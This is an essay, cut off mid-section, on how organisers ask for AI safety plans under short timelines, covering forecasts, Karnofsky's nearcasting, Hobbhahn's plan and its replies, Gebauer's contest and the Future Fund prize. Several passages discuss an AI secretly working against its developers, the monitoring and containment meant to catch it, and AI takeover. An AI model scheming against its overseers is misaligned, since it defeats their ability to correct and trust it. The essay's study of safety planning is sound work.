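# Eliciting AI safety strategies for short timelines to transformative AI

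## Short timelines, safety strategies and the ways of asking for them

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. An example would be a system that could do the work of most of the world's researchers and so fit several decades of invention into a few years. A "timeline" is a forecast of when some milestone in AI will arrive, and people with short timelines think that transformative AI may come within about two to four years.

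Some researchers with short timelines also fear that transformative AI could cause a catastrophe, and think that few detailed plans exist for preventing one in the time left. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, raised this concern as a public question in January 2025. Organisers have tried to get plans from a wider group of people through prize contests, essay competitions and calls for research proposals. These are forms of elicitation, which means using a designed question and procedure to draw out people's ideas or judgments.

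The organisers want a safety strategy, an account of who should do what, in what order, to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a very short one: frontier companies should pause together, and an international agreement should follow. This names the actors and the order, but a full strategy would also have to say who stops first, how each company checks that the others have stopped, and what happens if one carries on. An entry that works out only one of these parts, such as the checking, is a module.

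Anyone writing such a plan faces deep uncertainty, which means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, how events are linked, how likely they are, or how to value the outcomes. With AI, people disagree about all three, including whether automating AI research would make progress explode or run into some other bottleneck, how likely each result is, and how many years of delayed medical advances a given reduction in risk is worth.

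### How far the forecasters disagree

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI companies will reach certain milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines one of these, the automated coder, as the point at which a company building AGI (AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work) would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, arrives when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

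*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts of a more demanding and more public event. The institute surveyed a standing panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments). It counted a system as AGI only if companies could buy it, it beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and it cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. Panel members forecast the year in which more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists.

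Metaculus, an open forecasting platform, asks about two further events. The first is the arrival of a "weakly general" AI, which The Decoder describes as a single system with several skills, including solving the mathematics part of an American college entrance test from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The second is the "first general AI system", which has stricter criteria, including a two-hour conversation by text, image and audio in which judges try to tell the machine from a person. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies these criteria for a prediction market.

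| Forecaster and date | Event | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Unclear whether a deliberate slowdown counts | Median mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | As above | 35–65% before 2028 |
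| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | That this happens before 2100 (80% likely) | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | Weakly general AI, publicly announced | None stated | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | First general AI system, publicly announced | None stated | Median November 2030 |

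A median here is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The dates in the table range from 2027 to 2050, partly because the forecasters disagree and partly because they are forecasting different events. For example, a company could have a superhuman AI researcher in its own data centre in 2027 that no other firm could buy, which would not yet satisfy the panel's definition or the Metaculus questions. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, had the same problem when it charted how well-known forecasters had changed their AGI dates, and admitted that the common definition it used was "a bit of a stretch" for some of them.

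The conditions a forecast assumes matter as much as the events it predicts. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had never made clear whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and that some of them had assumed one thing while their documentation implied another. Their forecasts since then assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so someone planning to slow AI down would be trying to change the dates they give.

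The same August post contains a calculation simple enough to redo by hand. Call the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers the coding uplift, and suppose that the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Then the wait for an automated coder is

months = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)),

where u is today's uplift, U the uplift that an automated coder would bring, and D the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median guesses are u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5, which give about 21 months, or May 2028. Put in the 3.5-month doubling time that surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, after a correction for one unusually strong model, and the date moves up to November 2027. Put in an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, and it slips to the spring of 2030. Nobody has measured any of these inputs well. One of the authors at the AI Futures Project, explaining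 why Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder is earlier than Lifland's, guessed that outside the model's explicit parameters the biggest difference was "pure vibes-level".

The forecast dates moved much earlier in November, after METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, spent time inside the AI company Anthropic and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lifland and colleagues, the assessment found that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from AI. They convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher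 moved from about 2030 to 2027. The April dates for an automated coder have presumably moved earlier too, since a company that no longer needed human researchers would be unlikely to need human programmers.

It is unclear how much an outsider should make of this. METR could state its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible readings. Lifland and colleagues tried to work out why their model had missed the acceleration but reached no firm answer. Their methods still give arrival dates for the superhuman researcher that differ by more than a year, from a median of February 2027 in one version of the full model to mid-2028 when they extrapolate employees' own reports of how much AI helps them.

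In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the move went in the right direction but somewhat too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he argues that OpenAI and Google data on how their own staff use AI show it managing far shorter tasks than benchmark-based forecasts imply, and that the gap widened between June and October. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, because Anthropic has not released any of comparable detail, whereas METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. The most alarming and the most reassuring evidence therefore come from different companies and measure different things (the overall pace of progress and the length of task an AI can finish, respectively), so neither refutes the other.

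The forecasts of later dates also have weaknesses. The Forecasting Research Institute closed its survey in May, half a year before METR's assessment. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take humans 3.4 hours, with 80% success. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The same experts were less sceptical about impact than their AGI date suggests. On a scale of technologies devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, they gave a 35% chance that AI in 2040 would rank with electricity and another 35% chance that it would rank in one of the two levels above, which include agriculture and the rise of humans. Transformative AI probably belongs in the upper half of the scale.

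Metaculus's medians come from about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters, and the ranges around them are wide. The range for the first general system runs from March 2028 to October 2036. The range for weakly general AI began in September 2026, before the date of the forecast, either because some forecasters think an existing system already qualifies or because old predictions remain in the average. The median for weakly general AI has also shifted sharply before. The Decoder once reported it as January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year earlier.

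### Why a strategy is hard to ask for

Contest organisers cannot test a whole safety strategy by running it, as they can when comparing the speed of algorithms. The event a strategy prepares for has never happened and may happen only once, and the strategy's main claims concern matters such as whether rival companies would honour a pause while each suspects the others of cheating. Researchers can test some parts, such as a method for detecting secret training runs, but a plan can still fail because of how its parts interact, even if each worked in a trial.

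The person who writes a plan is also seldom the one who would carry it out. A joint pause needs the consent of executives at several competing firms, and the agreement after it needs governments. Even a plan for one company to act carefully depends on others. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the recipe and perhaps the model. The timeline determines which actors a plan can count on. A strategist with fifteen years can wait for legislation and for today's students to become senior researchers, but a plan for two years has to work mostly through people who already hold the relevant posts. An entry that ignores this may be useless even if it is otherwise sound.

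An answer that comes too late is worthless. A contest that opened in January 2027 and gave entrants four months and judges two would announce its winners in July 2027, which is one of the dates Lifland and colleagues get for the superhuman AI researcher from their simplest extrapolation. The deadline that matters for strategy is when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and that may be a different date. Mowshowitz lists this point of no return as something to forecast separately from the arrival of particular capabilities and a visible takeover by AI.

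Mowshowitz's test for a plan is a reason for organisers not to ask only for plans that fit the earliest date. He rejects any plan that assumes more time than 2027 allows, and any that assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later. He has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. The test is fair, but it is hard to meet in a few weeks and under a word limit, because entrants must in effect write two plans and say when to switch between them.

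### The instruments

Organisers have four main ways of asking for safety strategies. One is a prize contest, in which they pay only after the work is done, and only for the entries that the judges rank highest. Anyone who qualifies can enter, but the losers are not paid for their work, which affects who enters and how hard they work.

In a request for proposals, applicants describe research they want to do, and the funder pays for the projects that look most promising before the work is done. Many funders first ask for an expression of interest, a short application they use to decide who may write a full proposal. Applicants promise a strategy or result, which the funder receives months or years later.

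An open invitation that offers no money is the cheapest way to ask for strategies and the quickest to launch. Someone publishes a question, often on a blog or forum. Contributors may hope for attention or influence, or may simply care about the problem. No one is obliged to answer or to judge the answers.

A contest for critiques pays people to find what is wrong with an existing plan or argument, so it cannot supply a plan where none exists. It suits strategies rather well in one respect, because a reader cannot prove that a plan would work but can often show that one step depends on a false assumption, such as that governments will sign a treaty they have no reason to sign.

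### The parts of a call

Whichever instrument they choose, organisers have to publish a call, which is a text that invites entries and sets out the question, rules, format and criteria. For example, a hypothetical foundation might offer $50,000 for the best plan, in at most ten pages, for what the United States government should do if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher by December 2027. Three named researchers would choose the winning plan, and the foundation would send it to officials.

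The *question* is what the government should do. The foundation could have chosen a narrower question (how should the government check that a company has really paused?) or requested a forecast instead of advice. The *assumptions* are what the entrant has to take as given, here a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. A question with such a fixed premise is a conditional prompt. The organiser avoids an argument about dates, but the resulting plans may not fit any other date. The *addressee* is the person or body that the answer should advise. If the foundation had named the head of an AI company instead of the government, almost every sentence of a good entry would change.

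The *format* covers length, layout and deadline, and whether entrants may work in teams or use AI. Ten pages are enough to cover one module thoroughly, but a whole strategy only thinly. The *reward* is the $50,000, but other calls may offer a grant, a job interview, publication or nothing. The *judges'* knowledge and existing beliefs matter because entrants who can look up the judges will write to suit them. A judge who expects AGI next year will read an emergency plan very differently from one who expects it in 2050.

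The last part of the call is what the organisers will do with the answers, and it is the easiest to leave vague. Even a modest promise, such as sending the winning plan to officials, helps entrants judge who may read it and so how much background to explain. Organisers might instead publish every entry, hire the winner, fund further work on the best idea, or keep the results to themselves. If they don't state any use, entrants have to guess whether anyone able to act on their plans will see them.

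## Asking for a plan on the assumption that AI arrives soon

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, turned conditional prompts like the imaginary foundation's into a method. He thought AI could make this the most important century in history, but found it hard to decide what to fund because an action that helps under one theory of how AI will develop can do harm under another. For example, helping a careful company move faster might put powerful AI in better hands, but it would also leave everyone less time to make it safe.

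### Nearcasting

Karnofsky got around the problem by answering strategic questions as if the key events would happen in a world much like today's. He called this nearcasting, after the "nowcasts" in which election forecasters estimate who would win if people voted today. A nowcast is easier to make than a prediction of the actual result, and it gives forecasters a starting point. A nearcaster likewise first works out what people should do if someone builds transformative AI soon, with present methods, and then asks how a later arrival would change the advice.

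He also started with the near case because, if transformative AI does come soon, people will have little time to think when it arrives, so thinking done in advance is most valuable in that case. He hoped that people would repeat the exercise periodically and learn from how their conclusions changed, though he wouldn't call this even a "good" feedback loop. He conceded that people are arguably bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and that any nearcast would look silly in some respects afterwards. One commenter thought the name was an overstatement, since nowcasters have a track record that people planning for transformative AI lack. That seems right, and it is a reason to treat the answers as drafts.

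Karnofsky gave his own answer in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022). "Aligning" an AI means getting it to pursue what its developers intend. He imagined a leading company, Magma, whose managers have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within a year. Magma has between six months and two years to take special precautions before anyone else is likely to deploy such a system, either because it is well ahead or because its closest rivals are about as cautious as it is. Magma's AI may turn against people if deployed, but if Magma holds back, a less careful company may later deploy one that does.

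Karnofsky then worked through what Magma would want its AI systems for (safety research, defences against other companies' systems, evidence that might persuade governments to slow everyone down), what properties the systems would need, and how Magma might try to instil and test them. He concluded that the risk was "serious but not inevitable". Because he had fixed the conditions, other writers could later build on his work fairly directly. They reused Magma and its timetable, expanded his answer and drew up a possible plan for the company. Karnofsky also wrote stories that assumed AI would arrive early. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, on his blog Cold Takes, he imagined how things might go wrong if the world did little to prepare.

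He suggested a more drastic exercise for anyone trying to find out how hard alignment is. They imagine it has suddenly become clear that a company could build transformative AI within a few months, using today's techniques. They then write down an "anytime alignment" strategy, meaning the literal steps they would take. It covers which useful task they would train the AI to do, which small experiments they would run first, what behaviour they would need to see before going further, and how they would restrict the AI in the meantime. Next, they estimate the probability of catastrophe if a company followed the plan, show both to other people, ask those who disagree for their reasons, and revise.

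Asking for a probability of catastrophe along with the plan helps readers find where they disagree. Two readers may both call a plan "promising" when one thinks it leaves a 5% chance of catastrophe and the other thinks 50%. Once they have written down their figures, they can look for the step they disagree about.

### Hobbhahn's question

Marius Hobbhahn publicly asked a similar question in January 2025 in *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025). He said he had written the post with little effort, mostly to hear what others thought and to express concern. He knew of Karnofsky's nearcast and a checklist by Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, but thought both insufficient for the stakes, while acknowledging that neither man had meant to write a full plan.

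He imagined an AI company telling him that it fully believes it will build AGI by 2027 and will carry out his plan, "but we aren't willing to take more than a 3-month delay". He wanted to give that company the best possible answer.

The question gives the planner two to three years. The planner can assume that the plan will be carried out, and so need not persuade anyone. The question also limits delay, which rules out the simplest advice, to stop until the company knows that its system is safe. The limit is much tighter than the six to 24 months that Karnofsky allowed Magma. Hobbhahn defined AGI roughly as an AI that can replace a top researcher at an AI company with no loss of ability. He expected it in 2027, and expected companies to have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers a year later. He argued that there should be a plan for this if readers thought it more than about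 10% likely, even if they did not share his forecast.

He then told readers what else to assume:

- Researchers make no major breakthrough in understanding or supervising AI systems. They have somewhat better versions of the tools they had in January 2025.
- Governance does not change much. Governments may turn some voluntary commitments into law and require outside audits, but there is no major treaty and no bigger legislation in the United States or Britain.
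- AGI comes from the existing paradigm, a language model with extra software around it and a great deal of training by trial and error.
- Nobody is willing to stop racing.

Hobbhahn called these assumptions conservative, and they are conservative about safety research. However, he also listed much more optimistic conditions, which he hoped would hold and did not discuss further: the company's leaders are trustworthy enough to use their first AGI for safety research, no war derails the project, no foreign government sabotages it, and there is "sufficiently good international AI governance". It is hard to see how a world without a major treaty would get such governance. Someone answering the question would have to decide how much help to expect from outside the company.

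His own answer begins with two minimum requirements for the company. It must prevent anyone from stealing its most advanced model or the methods behind it, and it must ensure that the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research is not successfully working against its developers in secret. He then sorts his proposals into two layers. He thinks a plan missing any part of the first layer would very likely end in catastrophe, while the second layer reduces the risk substantially but has lower priority. He leaves out the third, fourth and fifth layers that a great plan would have, and compares the result to a car with brakes but no airbags or seat belts.

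The layers show a company what to drop first if it runs out of time, which an ordinary list of recommendations would not. Hobbhahn also names a main line of defence and a reserve, which swap roles if people can no longer read and trust the AI's written reasoning. In a few places he says what to keep if the full measure isn't feasible. For example, he doubts that any company could build the safety culture he would like in two or three years, so he asks for the part he considers most important, which is that the leaders agree beforehand what evidence would make them pause and then look for it.

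Hobbhahn wrote that a better plan would state how much risk the company accepts and how much it will spend on safety, and would combine measures that fail for different reasons, so that one catches what another misses. He also pointed out an inconsistency, since a company that refuses to wait more than three months might also refuse the higher running costs that his plan would impose. He thought every section could be a 50-page report of its own. He wanted readers to tell him what the first layer lacked or to defend a very different order of priorities, and was less interested in proposals that assumed substantially more time.

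### What readers sent back

The most consequential reply came from a commenter called Akash, who noticed that the assumptions had already settled who would act. If governments do not react in time, everything depends on the companies and on researchers who can influence them. Akash accepted this as a plausible assumption but wanted the plan to carry it in its name, as the short-timeline plan for a world in which governments stay out. He sketched what a plan for the opposite assumption would contain:

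- demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, and a set of people who have practised explaining the risks to senior officials and answering their objections
- instructions for the companies that are behind, if one company gets a lead that the others cannot close. They might merge with it and help, or make a joint and costly appeal to governments
- emergency preparations, so that governments notice an urgent danger and respond sensibly
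- finished proposals for a national or international AI project, and methods of checking compliance with a treaty, ready for the moment when governments become more worried.

Hobbhahn also wanted the demonstrations, but his plan includes almost none of the rest, even though all of it answers the question in his title. He replied that he would love to see someone write it up, and that writing his own post had been a good exercise in setting priorities. Another commenter thought a sudden rise in government involvement would also create an opportunity for a treaty, perhaps within a year.

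A second reader objected that the plan and most of the comments barely dealt with alignment. Hobbhahn had focused on monitoring and containing an AI that might be working against its developers. These measures help only if the company stops using a model after catching it misbehaving, and a company in a race might carry on. The reader sketched an alignment plan based on training AI to follow instructions instead of giving it its own ethical outlook. Hobbhahn's assumption of no breakthroughs allowed such a proposal, but it probably made alignment look less promising than it was, since the same reader thought existing techniques might make fair progress on it.

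Others thought the question stopped too early. One pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model roughly as capable as OpenAI's o1 about nine weeks after OpenAI did, probably without stealing anything. With a nine-week lead, a company that makes its own AGI safe has nine weeks to prevent someone else from building an unsafe one, and Hobbhahn had not explained how. Several commenters debated what to do if better algorithms let almost anyone build powerful AI. One put the chance of this at about 80% and did not want a plan that gave up in that case.

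A reader who broadly liked the plan questioned the claim that every item in the first layer was indispensable, since leaving one out could still lead to a good outcome, if only by luck. Hobbhahn agreed that he had put it too strongly. He meant that leaving one out would raise the risk above the level he thought humanity should accept, even though a bad outcome might still be far from certain. Karnofsky's probability estimate would have cleared up this kind of confusion at the start.

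Hobbhahn had also said he would love to see a prize for the best short-timeline plan, judged by a panel of experts, if a funder was interested. When a commenter asked how such a contest would work, Hobbhahn recommended keeping it simple. Someone was tempted to set it up with funding from Manifund, a website where people raise money for charitable projects, and thought it "could be a weekend project". Hobbhahn told them to go ahead and said he had judges in mind. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, offered to help.

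### Gebauer's contest

Six months later Peter Gebauer, who managed technical AI governance research at the ERA programme in Cambridge, published a proposal, *Contest for Better AGI Safety Plans* (Gebauer, 2025). He wanted entrants to assume that AGI might be two to four years away, that nobody would make a major safety breakthrough in that time, and that much about the future would remain uncertain. In his draft guidelines, he asked how "the world overall" might reach a good outcome if transformative AI arrives soon.

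| Prompt | Who acts | When the AI arrives | Delay allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, "anytime alignment" | Whoever is about to build it | Within a few months | Not stated |
| Karnofsky, Magma | One leading company | Within a year | 6 to 24 months |
| Hobbhahn | One company that will follow the plan | By 2027 | At most 3 months |
| Gebauer | "The world overall" | Within 2 to 4 years | Not stated |

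Entrants could choose their own format, but each entry had to open with a summary of 200 to 400 words and at least touch on five topics. The first two were how people overcome the technical difficulties of first building safe transformative AI and how they overcome the social and political ones. The third was which transformative uses come first and how they change the world. The fourth was how people either get safely through a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster, or coordinate to avoid it. The fifth was the plan's biggest uncertainties and weak points.

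Gebauer was looking for four qualities. A *concrete* entry would ideally include details such as a sample timeline, estimated costs, and which parts were essential and which were optional. A *modular* entry would work for more than one kind of organisation, such as a company, a government or a coalition. A *forecast-aware* entry would assume short timelines but respond to developments that changed them. A *counterfactually useful* entry would improve people's understanding, or expose an assumption they had overlooked, even if nobody carried it out in full.

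The last quality is the most realistic, because a company or government is unlikely to adopt a contest entry whole. The others conflict slightly with the guidelines. Gebauer said that he would reward modules as well as full plans, along with improvements to existing plans and attacks on them. Yet someone with an excellent method for verifying a pause would still have had to touch on all five points, including how the world evolves after the first transformative uses. He also criticized earlier contests as too short, too broad or too dependent on inexperienced people, but his own question is extremely broad.

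He drew up three budgets:

| Total | Prize money | First prize | Honourable mentions at $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $50,000–75,000 | $15,000–25,000 | $10,000–14,000 | 10 |
| About $100,000 | $30,000–50,000 | $20,000–30,000 | 12 |
| About $250,000 | $60,000–100,000 | $40,000–50,000 | 20 |

In the smallest version, only about a third of the money would have gone to entrants. Most of the rest would have paid for a part-time organiser over six months, reviewing, and spreading the winning ideas. The largest version added a retreat where the winners could refine their plans.

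Gebauer listed ways the contest might fail and proposed remedies for each. People might not enter, so he would recruit prestigious judges, offer many small prizes as well as large ones, and commit to spreading the best ideas. Entrants might submit poor work, so he would publish clear criteria, approach experienced people directly, and introduce entrants with complementary skills. Researchers might hold back finished work until the contest opened, a harmful delay when time is short, so he would make recently published work eligible for prizes.

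Senior researchers might be afraid to put their names to a speculative plan, so he proposed anonymous entry, private judging in which only finalists or winners became public, and a statement that taking part did not commit anyone to a particular timeline or probability of doom. He also suggested remedies for wasted judging time, inconsistent scores and conflicts of interest.

Gebauer planned to take entries for three months, close in late October 2025 and announce the winners about a month later. The contest probably never took place. He had raised no money when he proposed it, and in August 2026 his Manifund page still showed no sign of funding, a launch or a winner. Even on schedule, the winning plans would have appeared nearly 11 months after Hobbhahn asked his question. By then, anyone planning for the 2027 date would have used up a third or more of the available time.

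### The same question for three addressees

Hobbhahn addressed a company, Akash wanted plans that work through governments, and Gebauer addressed everyone. The four answers below illustrate how much the addressee matters. An entrant might give them to the same question, with only X changed: "Transformative AI will arrive within three years, and nobody will make a major safety breakthrough before then. What should X do?"

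| Answer | X is a leading AI company | X is the US government | X is "the world" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the first automated researchers to work mainly on safety | Allowed | Only if the government can require it or pay for it | Allowed, but covers one part of the problem |
| Inspect large training runs and halt the unsafe ones | Ruled out, except for the company's own runs | Allowed for runs on US territory | Allowed |
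| Have the United States and China agree on a limit and check each other | Ruled out, though the company can lobby for it | Half allowed, since China must also agree | Allowed |
| Have the companies that are behind stop competing and help the leader | Ruled out, except as an invitation | Allowed if the law permits it or can change in time | Allowed |

A company can act quickly within its own organisation but has little power beyond it. Addressing the question to a company therefore favours technical and managerial plans, even from entrants who believe that only a treaty would work. Hobbhahn's limit on delay narrows the range further by excluding a long voluntary pause, otherwise one of the few major steps a company can take alone.

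A government can bind several companies at once, but it cannot see or direct their daily research without the staff and legal power to do so. Plans that depend on the judgment of engineers at a particular firm have to be dropped or rewritten as rules that the engineers must follow. Three years is also too short for any plan that creates a new agency and waits for it to become expert before it acts. The better entries would probably rely on powers the government already has.

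When entrants address their plans to the whole world, no plan fails because the wrong person is reading it. This suits a problem in which everyone's choices affect everyone else's, and it should bring out plans in which companies and governments each do their part. But an entrant can assign every difficult step to somebody who has no reason to take it. For example, an entrant can write "The United States and China agree on a limit", although most of the difficulty lies in getting them to agree. Such a broad question also discourages people who know one part of the problem well and would have to guess about the rest. An organiser could reduce both problems by asking entrants to name, for every step, who takes it, what power they have to do so and why they would want to.

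### The case for assuming short timelines

The argument for these prompts has four premises: short timelines are likely enough to matter, they call for different actions from long ones, few plans for them exist, and asking people for plans will produce better ones. If all four are true, an organiser has good reason to ask for plans that assume AI arrives soon.

The first premise is the easiest to defend. Hobbhahn needed his readers to accept a chance of only about 10%, and even people who urge caution about early dates give figures at least that high. The philosopher Toby Ord, who argued earlier in 2026 that people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones, put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%. His median was 2038, and his 80% range was three to 100 years.

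Ord objects to planning only for the most likely arrival date. He divided a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known believers in short timelines, into US presidential terms. It gave a 28% chance that AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive in the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later still. Planning only for the most likely term would leave people unprepared nearly two times in three. It would also stop them from insuring against an early arrival and from using the extra years if AI came late. Ord pointed out that by 2035 there may be different leading companies, different technology, double-digit unemployment and a public that wants much stricter rules.

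Ord's objection is strong against anyone who assumes a date because they believe it, but weaker against a contest organiser, who can assume 2027 in one call and 2035 in another without believing either. Some narrowing of scenarios is also hard to avoid. BlueDot Impact points out in its notes that a planner who describes the future with ten parameters (the time until transformative AI, the difficulty of alignment and so on), each with five possible values, has 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, scenarios. It suggests dropping impossible combinations and concentrating on the scenarios that are most likely, most severe or most relevant to whoever will use the strategy. A conditional prompt narrows the set by fixing a few of the values in advance. Ord's objection then becomes a question of whether too many of the calls, taken together, assume early dates.

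The answer may depend on where they publish them. Ord thought that governments, academics and civil society should do more to prepare for AI arriving early. He thought people who already work on AI safety were doing so, and that some of them might be betting on an early arrival. Hobbhahn and Gebauer both posted on LessWrong, a forum read largely by people who work on AI safety. One critic doubted that even this group was preparing. He argued that researchers working on problems other than alignment almost never ask how to solve them if timelines turn out to be short.

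Probability also leaves out how much good a person could do in each case. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the two. Forethought, which studies how the world could handle the transition to advanced AI, compares companies fully automating AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For work that aims to prevent AI from taking over, the value of aiming at a particular scenario is

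value = p × r × V,

where p is the probability of the scenario, r is how far the work would reduce the chance of a takeover in it, and V is how good the future would be if no takeover happened. People who favour short timelines usually argue from r. Risks are higher and fewer people are working on them, so an extra person can achieve more. The note's contribution is to insist on V as well.

Two people at Forethought estimated V by multiplying the chances of avoiding other disasters, such as a tiny group seizing power or a society locking in bad values. One got 0.21 if AI arrives in 2027 and 0.27 if it arrives in 2035, and the other got 0.044 and 0.068. Their estimates are 29% and 54% higher for 2035, mainly because a very early arrival makes it easier for a few people to seize power. If the two dates are equally likely, work aimed at 2027 has to reduce the risk by 1.29 to 1.54 times as much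 as work aimed at 2035 to be worth choosing. If 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, those figures double to about 2.6 and 3.1.

These numbers are too uncertain to rely on. The estimators disagree by a factor of four or five about V, and they admit that on a different day they might have concluded that 2027 had the higher value. The formula is more useful, because anyone who uses it to argue that short timelines deserve priority has to say which of the three terms makes the difference.

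The note's practical conclusions are also more favorable to Hobbhahn than its title suggests. It says it is plausible that knowledgeable people who can start work at once should concentrate on short timelines, while funders should focus on AI arriving closer to 2035. It also lists detailed plans for using existing techniques among the most valuable things if AI comes soon. A prize contest for such plans would use both funders' money and experts' time. Forethought expects people to be scarcer than money on short timelines, so the contest's main drawback would be taking its best entrants and judges away from other work.

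The second premise is that different timelines call for different actions. This clearly holds for slow investments, such as teaching secondary-school pupils about AI safety, but less clearly for research. Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that theoretical work that would take people decades to finish can still be useful if AI arrives next year. Once AI systems can do research, someone has to tell them what to work on, and a half-finished theory is a better starting point than none. On this view, a plan for short timelines should include some of the slow, abstract work that planners usually cut first.

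Charbel-Raphaël, replying to Vladimir_Nesov, accepted that a half-finished paper is better than nothing but thought that short timelines still made such research about ten times less useful. Deep theory takes time away from work on systems that exist or soon will, and a wrong theory may send the AI systems that continue the research in a bad direction. Neither of them measured anything, and the factor of ten is a guess. Their disagreement depends mostly on how good future AI systems will be at choosing research directions for themselves. The better they are at this, the less they need guidance from unfinished human work.

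Hobbhahn similarly suggested that, with so little time, it might make sense for researchers to stop running most of their own experiments and write a hundred project proposals for AI systems to carry out later. He had not thought the idea through and said the objections might be overwhelming. If he and Nesov are even partly right, the actions that suit short and long timelines overlap more than the argument for conditional prompts implies.

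The overlap helps organisers because it makes a wrong assumption about the date less harmful. A commenter who disagreed with Ord, and who gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, expected most work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if timelines turned out longer. He thought work aimed at long timelines would transfer less well if they turned out shorter. His claim about short-timeline work is plausible for a method of securing a model against theft, which a company will want whenever the AI arrives, but less so for a strategy that depends on particular people being in office. A contest for whole strategies would attract many that depend on this.

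There seem to have been many partial plans but few complete strategies. Gebauer listed 11 existing "plans" or pieces of plans that he was glad to have, including Hobbhahn's post, Karnofsky's nearcasting and three separate proposals for an AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. He singled out two further documents as strong bases for new work, Google's account of its technical approach to AGI safety and a research agenda on governance by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The first is mainly technical and the second is about governance, so someone would still have to combine them. Hobbhahn's complaint was also about public plans. The companies may have had better ones in private, though he suspected that they needed outside criticism either way.

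The fourth premise, that asking will produce better plans, has the weakest support. Hobbhahn's post cost almost nothing and drew serious replies, including Akash's outline of a plan that works through governments. Later posts linked to it, and one of them, *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, appeared within the same month. But the links do not show that this work depended on Hobbhahn's post, since some of these people had been thinking about the subject for years and might have published anyway. Gebauer's main precedent, the Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest, paid out $275,000 and gave its hosts arguments they had not considered, but it concerned a single technical problem.

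Gebauer's best argument was that planning is a separate skill. An excellent researcher can still be poor at deciding what to do first and what to give up. He thought people had prepared badly for Covid-19 partly because too few had done this kind of work beforehand. A contest with Hobbhahn's question and serious prizes would have been a cheap way to find out whether people with that skill would come forward.

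## Asking for forecasts, scenarios or advice to a decision-maker

Nobody seems to have run a contest on Hobbhahn's question, but several organisers have run contests on questions that look similar. Suppose again that a company might train a superhuman AI researcher by December 2027. An organiser could ask how likely this is and pay whoever changes the organiser's mind. They could ask for a description of a 2045 in which everything has turned out well. Or they could ask what a particular minister should do about it this month.

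A safety strategy needs something from forecasts, scenarios and advice to decision-makers, but none of these is a strategy. A forecast gives a probability without a course of action, a scenario can leave out the difficult decisions, and advice to a minister covers only what the minister has the power to do.

### Paying for a change of mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for a single piece of writing, six times Gebauer's budget for his largest contest. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) said that their spending on AI depended on difficult judgments that outsiders had not scrutinised enough. They thought their concern with AI might be "a misguided sideshow", might deserve more money, or might be aimed at the wrong parts of the problem. They strongly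 suspected that at least one of these was true, and said that finding out would change how they spent hundreds of millions of dollars. They also wanted a decisive test of whether big prizes bring out such knowledge.

The fund published its own probabilities, and the prices it would pay to have them changed:

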